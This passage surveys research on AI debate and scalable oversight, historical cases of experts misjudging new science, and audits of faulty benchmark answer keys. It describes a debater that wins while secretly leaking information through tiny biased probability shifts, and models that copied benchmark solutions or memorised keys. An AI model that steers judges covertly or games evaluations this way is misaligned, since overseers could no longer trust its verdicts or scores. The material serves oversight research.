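Even when a claim has a definite answer, an argument about it can contain a flaw that nobody can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. A quick test tells Bob that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which no known method could find in a reasonable time. Alice says that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these ten statements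 are true. Bob knows that one is false but can't tell which, so he has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it. If he does, Alice divides that range into ten more and makes the same claim about each. After three rounds, the chance that he has picked the false statement every time is 1 in 1,000. Alice can argue this way without knowing where the factor is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by having Bob estimate the probability that each part of the argument is true. For example, he could give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. To beat him, Alice has to challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and she can't expect to gain by this if she knows no more than he does about where the flaw lies. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one if the argument is stable, meaning that slight errors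 in the estimates for the parts don't change the conclusion. Alice's argument about factors is unstable because a single false part overturns it. An unresolved concern is that some true claims may also have only unstable arguments in their favour.

### How little a person has to read

Human time is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the amount is surprisingly small. They treat a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob gives the number of one that he says is wrong, and the judge looks it up. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads at most

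$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that means 20 bits to read Bob's number and three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. The same approach covers every problem that debate can settle efficiently, with a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input.

This counts the bits the judge reads, not how hard they are to judge. Checking a logic gate takes no expertise, but deciding whether a clinical trial has a fatal flaw may take years of training. The theorem also assumes, once again, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open what happens when some of the steps are human judgements.

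Debate has other requirements that may not hold in practice. Both models must be equally able and have an incentive to argue against each other, and one of them must be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for methods that need only one model. None can work for every computation that relies on human judgements, because if a conclusion depends on every one of them, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider conclusions that would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgements, as reported by the model, and would survive changes to any 1% of them. To reverse it, the model must misreport more than 100. A verifier who puts 300 randomly chosen questions to real people has about a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported answer:

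$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The full protocol also has to check that the model asked the right questions, but the reduction in work comes from this kind of sampling. Chen and colleagues think it natural to require such robustness, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest achieving it by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote.

### When every judge believes the same false theory

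Each of these protocols ends with a small question that somebody answers. In the protocols that consult people, their answer counts as correct by definition. This is harmless for a question like whether 99 is prime, but it is a serious restriction if the model has discovered something that contradicts what its judges believe.

Suppose the blood-pressure drug really does slow the nerve disease, but every neurologist has been wrongly taught that molecules of its type cannot pass from the blood into the brain. Alice says that the drug works and Bob says that it doesn't. Bob challenges the step at which the drug enters the brain, so the judge has to decide only whether such a molecule can get in. The judge says no, and Bob wins. The verdict is false even though the debate worked as intended, finding the decisive step and using a single human judgement to settle it.

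Adding more judges would not correct a mistake that most of them share. If 95% of all neurologists would wrongly say no, the protocol with several raters favours a debater who predicts 95%, and asking 1,000 neurologists instead of 20 only estimates that percentage more precisely. A majority vote corrects independent errors, but these judges learned the same wrong theory, so the majority will be wrong too. Having a conclusion that could survive changes to 1% of the judgements doesn't help much either, because a false theory affects every question that depends on it, and those may account for far more than 1%. Training on the verdicts would also reward debaters for predicting what the neurologists would say, as a human simulator does.

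Alice may still be able to persuade the judge if somebody has measured the drug in patients' brain tissue. She can steer the debate to that measurement, which the judge may accept more readily than a challenge to the theory. A debate can overturn a false belief when evidence against it exists and the judge will take that evidence seriously. If nobody has made the measurement, or if the judge dismisses it as contamination because the theory implies the drug can't be there, Alice has no other way to persuade the judge.

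Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They note that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they suggest picking better judges, training them and finding out which questions they can't judge reliably. They also worry about judges who lack knowledge of the subject. In principle, someone who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can still follow an argument of the form "this is the B of the C, there is only one C, and each C has only one B, so there is only one of these". They leave to experiment whether people can do this reliably, without missing a hidden flaw. Some expert reasoning also can't be reduced to rules that a layman can apply without understanding. If a discovery depends on a new concept or a new way of weighing evidence, the debater first has to convince the judge that the method is sound,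 and Irving and colleagues concede that this might be impossible. It is also hard to weigh several pieces of evidence together using a method that follows a single line of argument, especially when the pieces aren't independent.

### Allowing for human mistakes

A paper from September 2026 drops the assumption that human answers are correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc consider a person who questions one AI model about a claim that is true or false whatever the person thinks. Two rates describe each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out properly. In the worst case a botched check always lets the claim through, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

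$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q̄, and a failed check ends the review in rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 20 (1/0.05). The first theorem guarantees this limit however cleverly the model answers, as long as the two rates are right. The second theorem gives a minimum probability that the reviewer accepts a true claim. This minimum is a product with one factor for each check the reviewer needs, and each factor is c times the chance that the model answers adequately.

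Zhang and colleagues apply this to Freivalds' check, where q is one half. Suppose the person carries out each check properly about 99% of the time, and the model answers adequately 99% of the time. Each pass then nearly doubles the score, which reaches 20 on the fifth pass. The person accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. A person who multiplies the matrices directly makes a mistake up to 6.2% of the time and so misses the 5% target, even though direct multiplication is an exact test. The comparison depends on how tiring the two tasks are, which Zhang and colleagues had to assume. When they assume that direct multiplication is half as tiring, it also meets the target.

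More checks give less protection than one might hope if each reveals little. Suppose a conference timetable has to satisfy 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, a single check will miss it 99% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks properly, the score reaches 20 only after more than 300 passes. A correct timetable would have to pass every one of those checks, and the organiser might reject it because of a single slip. The theorem's guarantee for correct timetables is therefore 0.9 multiplied by itself more than 300 times, which is practically zero.

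If the neurologists' theory makes them certain to misjudge a check, c is zero for that check and q̄ is one, so a pass adds nothing to the score. But they can apply the formula correctly only if they know that c is zero, and people who share a false theory have no reason to think it is. They would more likely enter a high value for c, and the 5% limit would then no longer hold. Testing them on questions with known answers wouldn't settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues require c to hold for every check and every way the model might answer, and an average success rate can't establish that. Nobody has yet measured c for people doing such reviews.

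### What else a winning argument can carry

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), another paper from the same month, concerns debates that reach the right verdict. In its example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can win with true evidence chosen to hint that neglected maintenance is the cause, a question nobody asked the judge to decide.

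They prove that this is possible in the 2023 debate protocol with random human answers. Alice reports a probability at every step, and Bob has to tolerate small errors because he can only estimate the right figure himself. Alice can therefore add a tiny amount Δ to each figure if the hidden answer is yes and subtract it if the answer is no. Their first theorem shows that, if Δ is small enough, her chance of winning stays within about one percentage point of what the underlying calculation gives. A larger Δ makes it likely that Bob will catch her. Another theorem shows that the information revealed about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to

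$$\Delta^2 T$$

where T is the number of steps, until the debate has revealed a fixed share of what there was to know. The leak is slow. With K = 1, the first theorem allows a Δ of less than 0.0005, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps.

The theorems show that the transcript can carry information the judge didn't ask for, but not that the judge will notice it or come to believe something false. Holland and colleagues warn that a debater could use true evidence to steer a judge's beliefs, but their theorems measure only the information disclosed. Still, a scientist who reads a winning argument for a new drug may take away more than the verdict, which is all the debate tested.

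They also offer a partial remedy, in which Bob adds up Alice's deviations over a series of steps and objects if the deviations lean consistently in one direction. For true claims, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose lean is large enough to show up over the series wins less than 1% of the time. Longer series reveal smaller leans but give the verifier more to check, and the guarantee covers only a steady lean.

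## How experts have judged new science before the evidence was in

Geologists in the 1920s were in the same position as the imaginary neurologists who had all learned the same false theory. When the geologists judged the theory of continental drift, nobody knew whether it was right, but later discoveries settled the question.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. He set out his evidence in *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* (1915). The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of Mesosaurus, a small aquatic reptile, are found only in southern Africa and South America. Glaciers left debris of roughly the same age in parts of India and Africa that are now hot.

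Geologists already knew most of these facts. They explained the fossils with land bridges that had once joined the continents and later sunk into the sea. Wegener objected that continents consist of lighter rock resting on denser rock, so a land bridge could not sink. His critics made a better objection, that no known force could move a continent. Wegener had suggested the tides and a weak effect of the Earth's rotation, but Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, calculated that both were far too feeble to push continents through the solid rock of the ocean floor.

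Jeffreys was right that Wegener had the forces wrong. Wegener was also wrong about the speed, because he relied on longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres. The checkers found two real errors, but most of them mistakenly treated the lack of a known mechanism as strong evidence that the continents had not moved, and rejected the whole idea. An AI model's proposal could easily be rejected in the same way if the model suggested a drug that works but gave the wrong reason for it.

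Better arguments made little difference. In the late 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents. This is close to the modern explanation, but nobody could observe the currents, and most geologists in Europe and North America remained unconvinced. Continental drift had more support in South Africa, where Alexander du Toit and others could examine the matching rocks directly.

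Magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, eventually settled the matter. Many rocks keep a record of the direction of the Earth's field at the time they formed. In the 1950s, physicists compared old rocks from Europe and North America and found that they pointed to different positions for the magnetic pole. The disagreement mostly disappeared if the Atlantic had once been closed. Ships towing magnetometers then found stripes on the ocean floor, in which the rock's magnetisation alternated in direction. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained them in 1963. New floor forms at a ridge in the middle of the ocean, records the current direction of the field, which reverses from time to time, and moves away on both sides. If so, the stripes should be symmetrical about the ridge, and their distance and age should give the speed of the floor. For example, if rock 780,000 years old lies 35 kilometres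 from the ridge, then

$$v = \frac{35\ \text{km}}{780{,}000\ \text{years}} \approx 4.5\ \text{cm per year}$$

In 1966, measurements across a ridge in the South Pacific showed magnetic stripes that were almost perfectly symmetrical. Most earth scientists accepted continental drift within a few years, more than half a century after Wegener proposed it. Reviewers had also misjudged the work of Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist who had the same idea about the stripes as Vine and Matthews. Two leading journals rejected his paper in 1963, and one reviewer thought it was better suited to a cocktail party.

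### The aether

Nineteenth-century physicists made the opposite mistake with the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to fill all of space and carry light. Light behaves like a wave, and every other wave they knew travelled through something. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that mechanics had already explained sound, fluids and heat, so it seemed natural to explain light the same way. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe light as an electromagnetic wave, wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets.

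The theory also passed a demanding test. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel used it to predict that flowing water would drag light along at a fraction of the water's own speed:

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}$$

Here n is the refractive index, the factor by which the material slows light. For water it is about 1.33, so the fraction is about 0.43. Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through moving water in 1851 and found roughly this fraction.

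A successful numerical prediction is about as good a check as science has, and the theory was still false. The reason is that Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, predicts the same number without an aether. If v is the speed of the water and c the speed of light in a vacuum, relativity's rule for combining speeds gives

$$\frac{c/n + v}{1 + v/(nc)} \approx \frac{c}{n} + v\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

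Fizeau could not have compared the two theories, because nobody had thought of the second one. He was like someone whose tests cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, except that he had no reason to suspect an alternative.

The theory ran into trouble when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the aether in 1887. Their instrument, an interferometer, splits a beam of light in two, sends the halves along paths at right angles and brings them back together. An aether wind should delay one half slightly more than the other. Turning the instrument by 90 degrees would swap the delays and shift the pattern where the beams meet, by a number of wavelengths equal to

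$$\Delta N \approx \frac{2L}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

The light travelled about 11 metres along each path (L), its wavelength (λ) was about 550 billionths of a metre, and the Earth orbits the sun at about 30 kilometres a second (v). The pattern should therefore have moved by about 0.4 of a wavelength. Michelson and Morley reported that any movement was less than a twentieth of that.

Physicists still believed in the aether after this. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion through it, by about five parts in a billion at the Earth's speed, exactly enough to hide the effect. By 1904 Lorentz had a theory in which practically no experiment could reveal motion through the aether. Its equations contained a second time variable for moving objects. Zahavy says that predecessors of Einstein such as Henri Poincaré called this variable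 "fictitious time". Einstein treated it as ordinary time and no longer needed the aether.

The interferometer had ruled out an aether with a detectable wind. The aether that remained in Lorentz's theory couldn't be checked at the time, since it made no difference to any measurement. Physicists gradually abandoned it because relativity needed fewer assumptions and led to further discoveries. But discarding whatever seems to make no difference isn't always safe. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a simulated physical system in which five changes appeared not to affect the measured predictions. Only one of them was truly redundant, and the other four corresponded to quantities that the system conserves.

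A good record helped mislead astronomers of the same period. Urbain Le Verrier used Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit to work out where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, he again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit by changing the law of gravity. A model trained on astronomers' approval in 1880 would probably have received a higher reward for proposing Vulcan than for proposing curved space.

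Science corrected these errors, and that counts in favour of human checking. But the corrections took decades, and safety research on fast-improving AI models may not have that long. They also depended heavily on new measurements. Holmes made his argument more than thirty years before the stripes persuaded his colleagues.

### From famous mistakes to counts

People remember Wegener because he was right, and have mostly forgotten the many rejected ideas that were wrong. Some geologists, for instance, explained the separation of the continents by supposing that the Earth had expanded, and their colleagues correctly rejected that idea too. To estimate how often experts are wrong, researchers have to start from everything the experts judged, before anyone knows which ideas were right.

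In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) came close to testing how well experts judge new science before the evidence is in. They examined 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, and counted citations to the 808 that were eventually published. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. Editors rejected 12 of these without sending them to reviewers.

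This sounds damning, but the journals accepted only about 6% of what they received, or roughly one in thirteen of the papers that were later published. Editors who chose among those papers by lottery would have had a fair chance of missing all 14:

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{13}\right)^{14} \approx 0.33$$

So the result gives little reason to think that the journals were biased against important work, but it does suggest that they weren't especially good at spotting it. They did better with less important papers. Papers that editors rejected outright went on to receive fewer citations than papers rejected after review, and papers that reviewers scored higher received more citations than those they scored lower.

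However, a highly cited paper can still be wrong. Researchers cite papers because the topic is popular or the method is useful, and sometimes because the conclusion is notoriously wrong. Publication in a famous journal also attracts citations by itself, which may partly explain the success of the accepted papers.

In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) studied more than two million papers published soon after the training data of five language models ended. They calculated each abstract's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, under each of the five models. Papers on magazines' lists of the year's breakthroughs had higher perplexity than average. The papers with the highest perplexity were unusually common among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work.

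Reviewers seem to find improbable papers hard to judge. Among 8,005 conference papers with public reviews, the more improbable ones tended to get ratings that varied more, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models Zhang and Evans used in this analysis. The improbable papers also received more of the very highest ratings. But the correlation between improbability and average rating was as low as 0.03, so improbability is almost no help in deciding whether to accept a particular paper. Ratings, like citations, measure how scientists received the work, and reviewers can rate a false result highly.

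### Predicting what an experiment will show

A fairer test asks experts to predict a result before the experiment is run. Psychologists and economists have done this with replications, in which a new team repeats a published study to see whether the finding holds up. In some projects, researchers first traded contracts that paid out if a given finding replicated, so the market price served as a forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. The markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of them. About half of the findings replicated, so coin tosses would have been right about half the time.

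In 2018, a team led by Colin Camerer published replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen of the findings replicated, and a prediction market of researchers had correctly predicted the outcome for 18 of the 21. This suggests that experts can tell a good deal about a finding before anyone has repeated it.

The forecasters had useful evidence, however. The original study had already produced data, and any trained reader can recognise weak statistics as a warning sign. Surprising findings also replicate less often than unsurprising ones, so a forecaster gains by doubting them. That habit is sensible across a hundred psychology papers, most of which are not revolutionary, but it would have led a forecaster to bet against Wegener's theory of continental drift.

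Without the original data, experts do worse. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes BrainBench, a test that pairs the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with an altered version. The altered version has the same background and methods but a different result, such as a decrease in brain activity instead of an increase. The 171 neuroscientists tested picked the real abstract 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who rated themselves most expert on a question reached 66%. Language models averaged 81%, with the version they assigned a higher probability counted as their choice.

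Some of the same researchers later trained a very small model almost entirely on neuroscience papers, and it roughly matched the human experts. Many results seem to follow patterns in the earlier literature that a model can learn without much general ability. Such models are therefore promising as extra checkers for ordinary science. They are less promising for discoveries, because a result that breaks with the earlier literature can't be predicted correctly from those patterns. BrainBench also treats published results as correct, and some of them are false.

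AI researchers have done no better at predicting results in their own field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues showed experts pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better in experiments. On questions about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, while a model trained for the task and able to search the literature was right 64.4% of the time.

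### Research ideas before and after the work

Developers who want a model to make discoveries may reward it for ideas that experts find promising. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) tested how well experts' ratings of research ideas match their ratings of the finished work. In earlier research, experts had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In this study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either the model or a human expert. Each spent over a hundred hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

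The AI-written ideas lost much more of their appeal. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects the changes in average score, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Quality that reviewers rated | Change for AI-written ideas | Change for ideas by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

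Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI-written ones an average of 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ones 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The AI-written ideas no longer scored higher, but the second difference was too small, given the sample size, to show that the human ideas were better.

The human experts' ideas kept nearly all their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so the reviewers had not been careless across the board. One possible explanation is how the AI-written ideas were chosen. The system generated about 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the best-looking few out of thousands tends to select ideas that look better than they are. Training a model on experts' first impressions would repeatedly apply the same kind of selection.

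The study is small, its ideas came from a 2024 system, and newer models may well do better. The final scores are still opinions, although the reviewers could now see experimental results. Laboratory tests of AI proposals measure the outcome directly.

### Models that know only the past

Ideally, researchers would repeat the continental drift episode with a few hundred different discoveries and count how often the checkers were right. Living experts can't be the checkers because they can't forget what they know. A language model trained only on text written before a certain date, such as 1905 or 1930, might be able to fill that role. Researchers could show it a later discovery alongside a false rival and record which one it rates as more likely to be true.

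Telling a modern model to pretend it lacks later knowledge is much cheaper, but it works badly. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly connected to the question. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written dated most of the continuations to around the twenty-first century. In another experiment, up to a fifth of the answers contained giveaways, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914.

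A model trained on modern text is especially likely to misjudge old scientific ideas. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) points out that such a model would place "ether" far from other scientific terms, although earlier scientists considered it a respectable concept. The model would reject the ether for reasons that no physicist had in 1880.

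Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, which learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is about half the size and has a cutoff of 1913. Another model, *GPT-1905*, has Lorentz's electron theory in its training text but not special relativity, so it would be well placed to judge the dispute over the aether.

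So far, researchers have mainly tested whether these models really lack later knowledge. One method measures how improbable a model finds descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

A higher number means a bigger surprise. For TypewriterLM and Talkie-1930, the number begins to rise around the cutoff date and stays higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stays flat. The rise is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, finds a similar rise in other models trained on older text, including one whose training collection contained the test text.

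Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about events. The best-recalling version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of only 0.6% of events after 1913, by a lenient standard. But it showed knowledge of only 20.3% of the events before 1913, which it was supposed to know. If it recalls leaked events about as often as legitimate ones, then roughly 3% of the later events had leaked into its training:

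$$\frac{0.6}{20.3} \approx 0.03$$

This is a rough estimate. A leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than a legitimate one, so it would be harder to recall and the true share would be higher. But the lenient standard may count a lucky guess as knowledge.

Some leaks have mundane causes. A library may date a whole journal by the year of its first issue, so later volumes get past the date filter. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this kind of source. Modern editors also add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages can insert modern facts, and that Talkie-1930 has picked up details of the Second World War and the United Nations. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a subtler leak through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built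 from modern text may give a compact form to a term that became common only later, which hints that the term will matter.

Even a few leaks of later knowledge could ruin a test of scientific judgement. The natural subjects for such a test are famous discoveries, which a modern editor is also most likely to mention in a footnote. One sentence about Einstein might lead a model to favour relativity for the wrong reason.

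Nobody appears to have published such a test yet. Levine and colleagues propose a harder test of whether a model can arrive at later inventions and discoveries by itself. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no attempt to find out. Judging someone else's theory should be easier than inventing it, and it is closer to what a human checker does.

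Present models may be too weak even for that. TypewriterLM correctly answered 27.9% of a difficult set of school science questions, and Talkie-1930 answered 35.6%. Most of the questions offer four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. If either model rejected relativity, the reason might be the limits of early physics or the limits of the model. Researchers could separate these by also testing the model on discoveries that scientists had accepted before the cutoff. If it can't tell those discoveries from false alternatives, it isn't a useful stand-in for the experts of its time.

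Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to different answers, but fell well behind commercial models when they had to write their own answers. A test of judgement would therefore work better if it compared probabilities, as BrainBench does, than if it asked for a verdict in conversation. It would also need convincing false alternatives written in the style of the period. These will be hard to produce, since Underwood and colleagues (2025) found that even experts often struggled to decide whether a passage was plausible for 1914.

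## Audits of answer keys written by experts

Researchers can also catch experts' mistakes by auditing answer keys, without waiting decades for new evidence. The hardest tests for AI models consist of questions that specialists write near the limit of their own knowledge, and other specialists usually review the answers before developers use them to mark models. When auditors later recheck these answers, the share of faulty entries they find measures how well experts check difficult claims. The ground truth is only a closer second look, so an audit misses any error that the auditors don't recognise.

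### How often the keys were wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a test of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written by specialists around the world and meant to be the last closed-ended academic test of its kind. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and Crow, its agent for searching the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Papers can be wrong too, so the 30% is only an estimate. The test's makers later did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

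The way the makers collected questions probably let in many of the errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. The makers also kept only questions that leading models failed, and a model will almost always fail a question with a wrong key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The makers then keep all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones:

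$$\frac{50}{50 + 190} \approx 21\%$$

The error rate rises from 5% among the submissions to 21% in the finished test. Better models would raise it further by eliminating more of the sound questions.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had a more careful review. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians checked every problem, and Epoch AI reported that a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In June 2026, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical".

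Some of the gap between 5% and 42% may come from a stricter standard or from problems that Epoch added later, but the gap still suggests that a second expert often misses errors that the first one missed. The hardest problems were no more likely to need changes. Epoch corrected or removed 38% of the 50 research-level problems and 43% of the other 300. But it removed 7 of the 50 and only 5 of the 300, so errors in the hardest problems may be harder to fix.

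SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real open-source software. The answer key for each task is a set of automatic tests that a model's solution must pass. Three experts independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a working solution that used a different name failed.

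OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the set's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgements, counting 200 as broken. Engineers, five per task, also reviewed the 286 and counted 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

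Some of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro help models, because tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The highest pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

### When a strong model disagrees with the key

OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by starting from tasks that a strong model kept failing. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the same approach in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, using 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They took the 98 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong and gave each to a physicist who worked in that area. The physicists blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and the model in only 8.

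This doesn't mean that the model was right 90 times, because some of the 86 questions had no single right answer. One question from another physics test, CritPt, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Elsewhere the model was plainly right. On a question about the tension in a rope around three balls, a grading program gave it no credit for the first of these expressions because the key contained the second:

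$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$$

After the team removed the faulty questions and regraded the rest, GPT-5.6-Sol's average on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Ansari and colleagues also cite HLE-Verified, another corrected version of the exam, which produced substantially higher scores. Part of the rise comes simply from removing questions the model had been marked wrong on. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would by itself raise an average of 47.3% to about 82%, so the new score is only as reliable as the physicists' decisions about which questions to drop. The physicists could also read the model's answers, and a persuasive solution may have swayed some of them.

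Auditors often start with the tasks a model failed, so the error rates they find don't apply to the whole test. If the 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI didn't audit were all sound, 16% of the full set would be flawed. The true share is probably higher, since a few of the unaudited tasks must have flaws too.

| Test | Questions the auditors examined | Faulty questions | Share of the full set |
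|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology (text only) | All 321 | About 30% contradicted the literature | About 30% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics (text only) | 98 of 202, all of which a strong model failed | 86 | At least 43% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which a strong model often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | 249 by the engineers' count | At least 34% |

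Before the big revision of FrontierMath, disagreement between models' answers and the benchmark's grading had exposed smaller faults, or at least could have. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a grading fault had caused correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 to be rejected. Several models had also correctly solved a public problem exactly as written, but the wording contained a mistake and the key answered the version its author had intended.

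A model that has memorised or copied an answer key can't expose errors in it, because the model will agree with the key whether or not it is right. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

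### Training on a faulty key

Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score well on flawed questions could penalise correct reasoning. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 97% of its answers are true, but 10% of the answers in the key are wrong. Assume also that the model is equally accurate on every kind of question and that its mistakes never match the key's.

| | Key is right (900 questions) | Key is wrong (100 questions) |
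|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 873 accepted | 97 rejected |
| Model is wrong | 27 rejected | 3 rejected |

The model scores 87.3%, and 97 of its 127 rejected answers, or 76%, are true. For a model that is right only 90% of the time, 90 of 190 rejected answers, or 47%, would be true. As a model improves, a larger share of its rejected answers are true.

A model that reproduced the key, mistakes included, would score 100%, although only 90% of its answers would be true. Training would reward it more than the model that is right 97% of the time. As with the mislabelled videos of the vault, the model would repeat mistakes on new questions only if they follow a pattern, such as a misconception the key's writers share.

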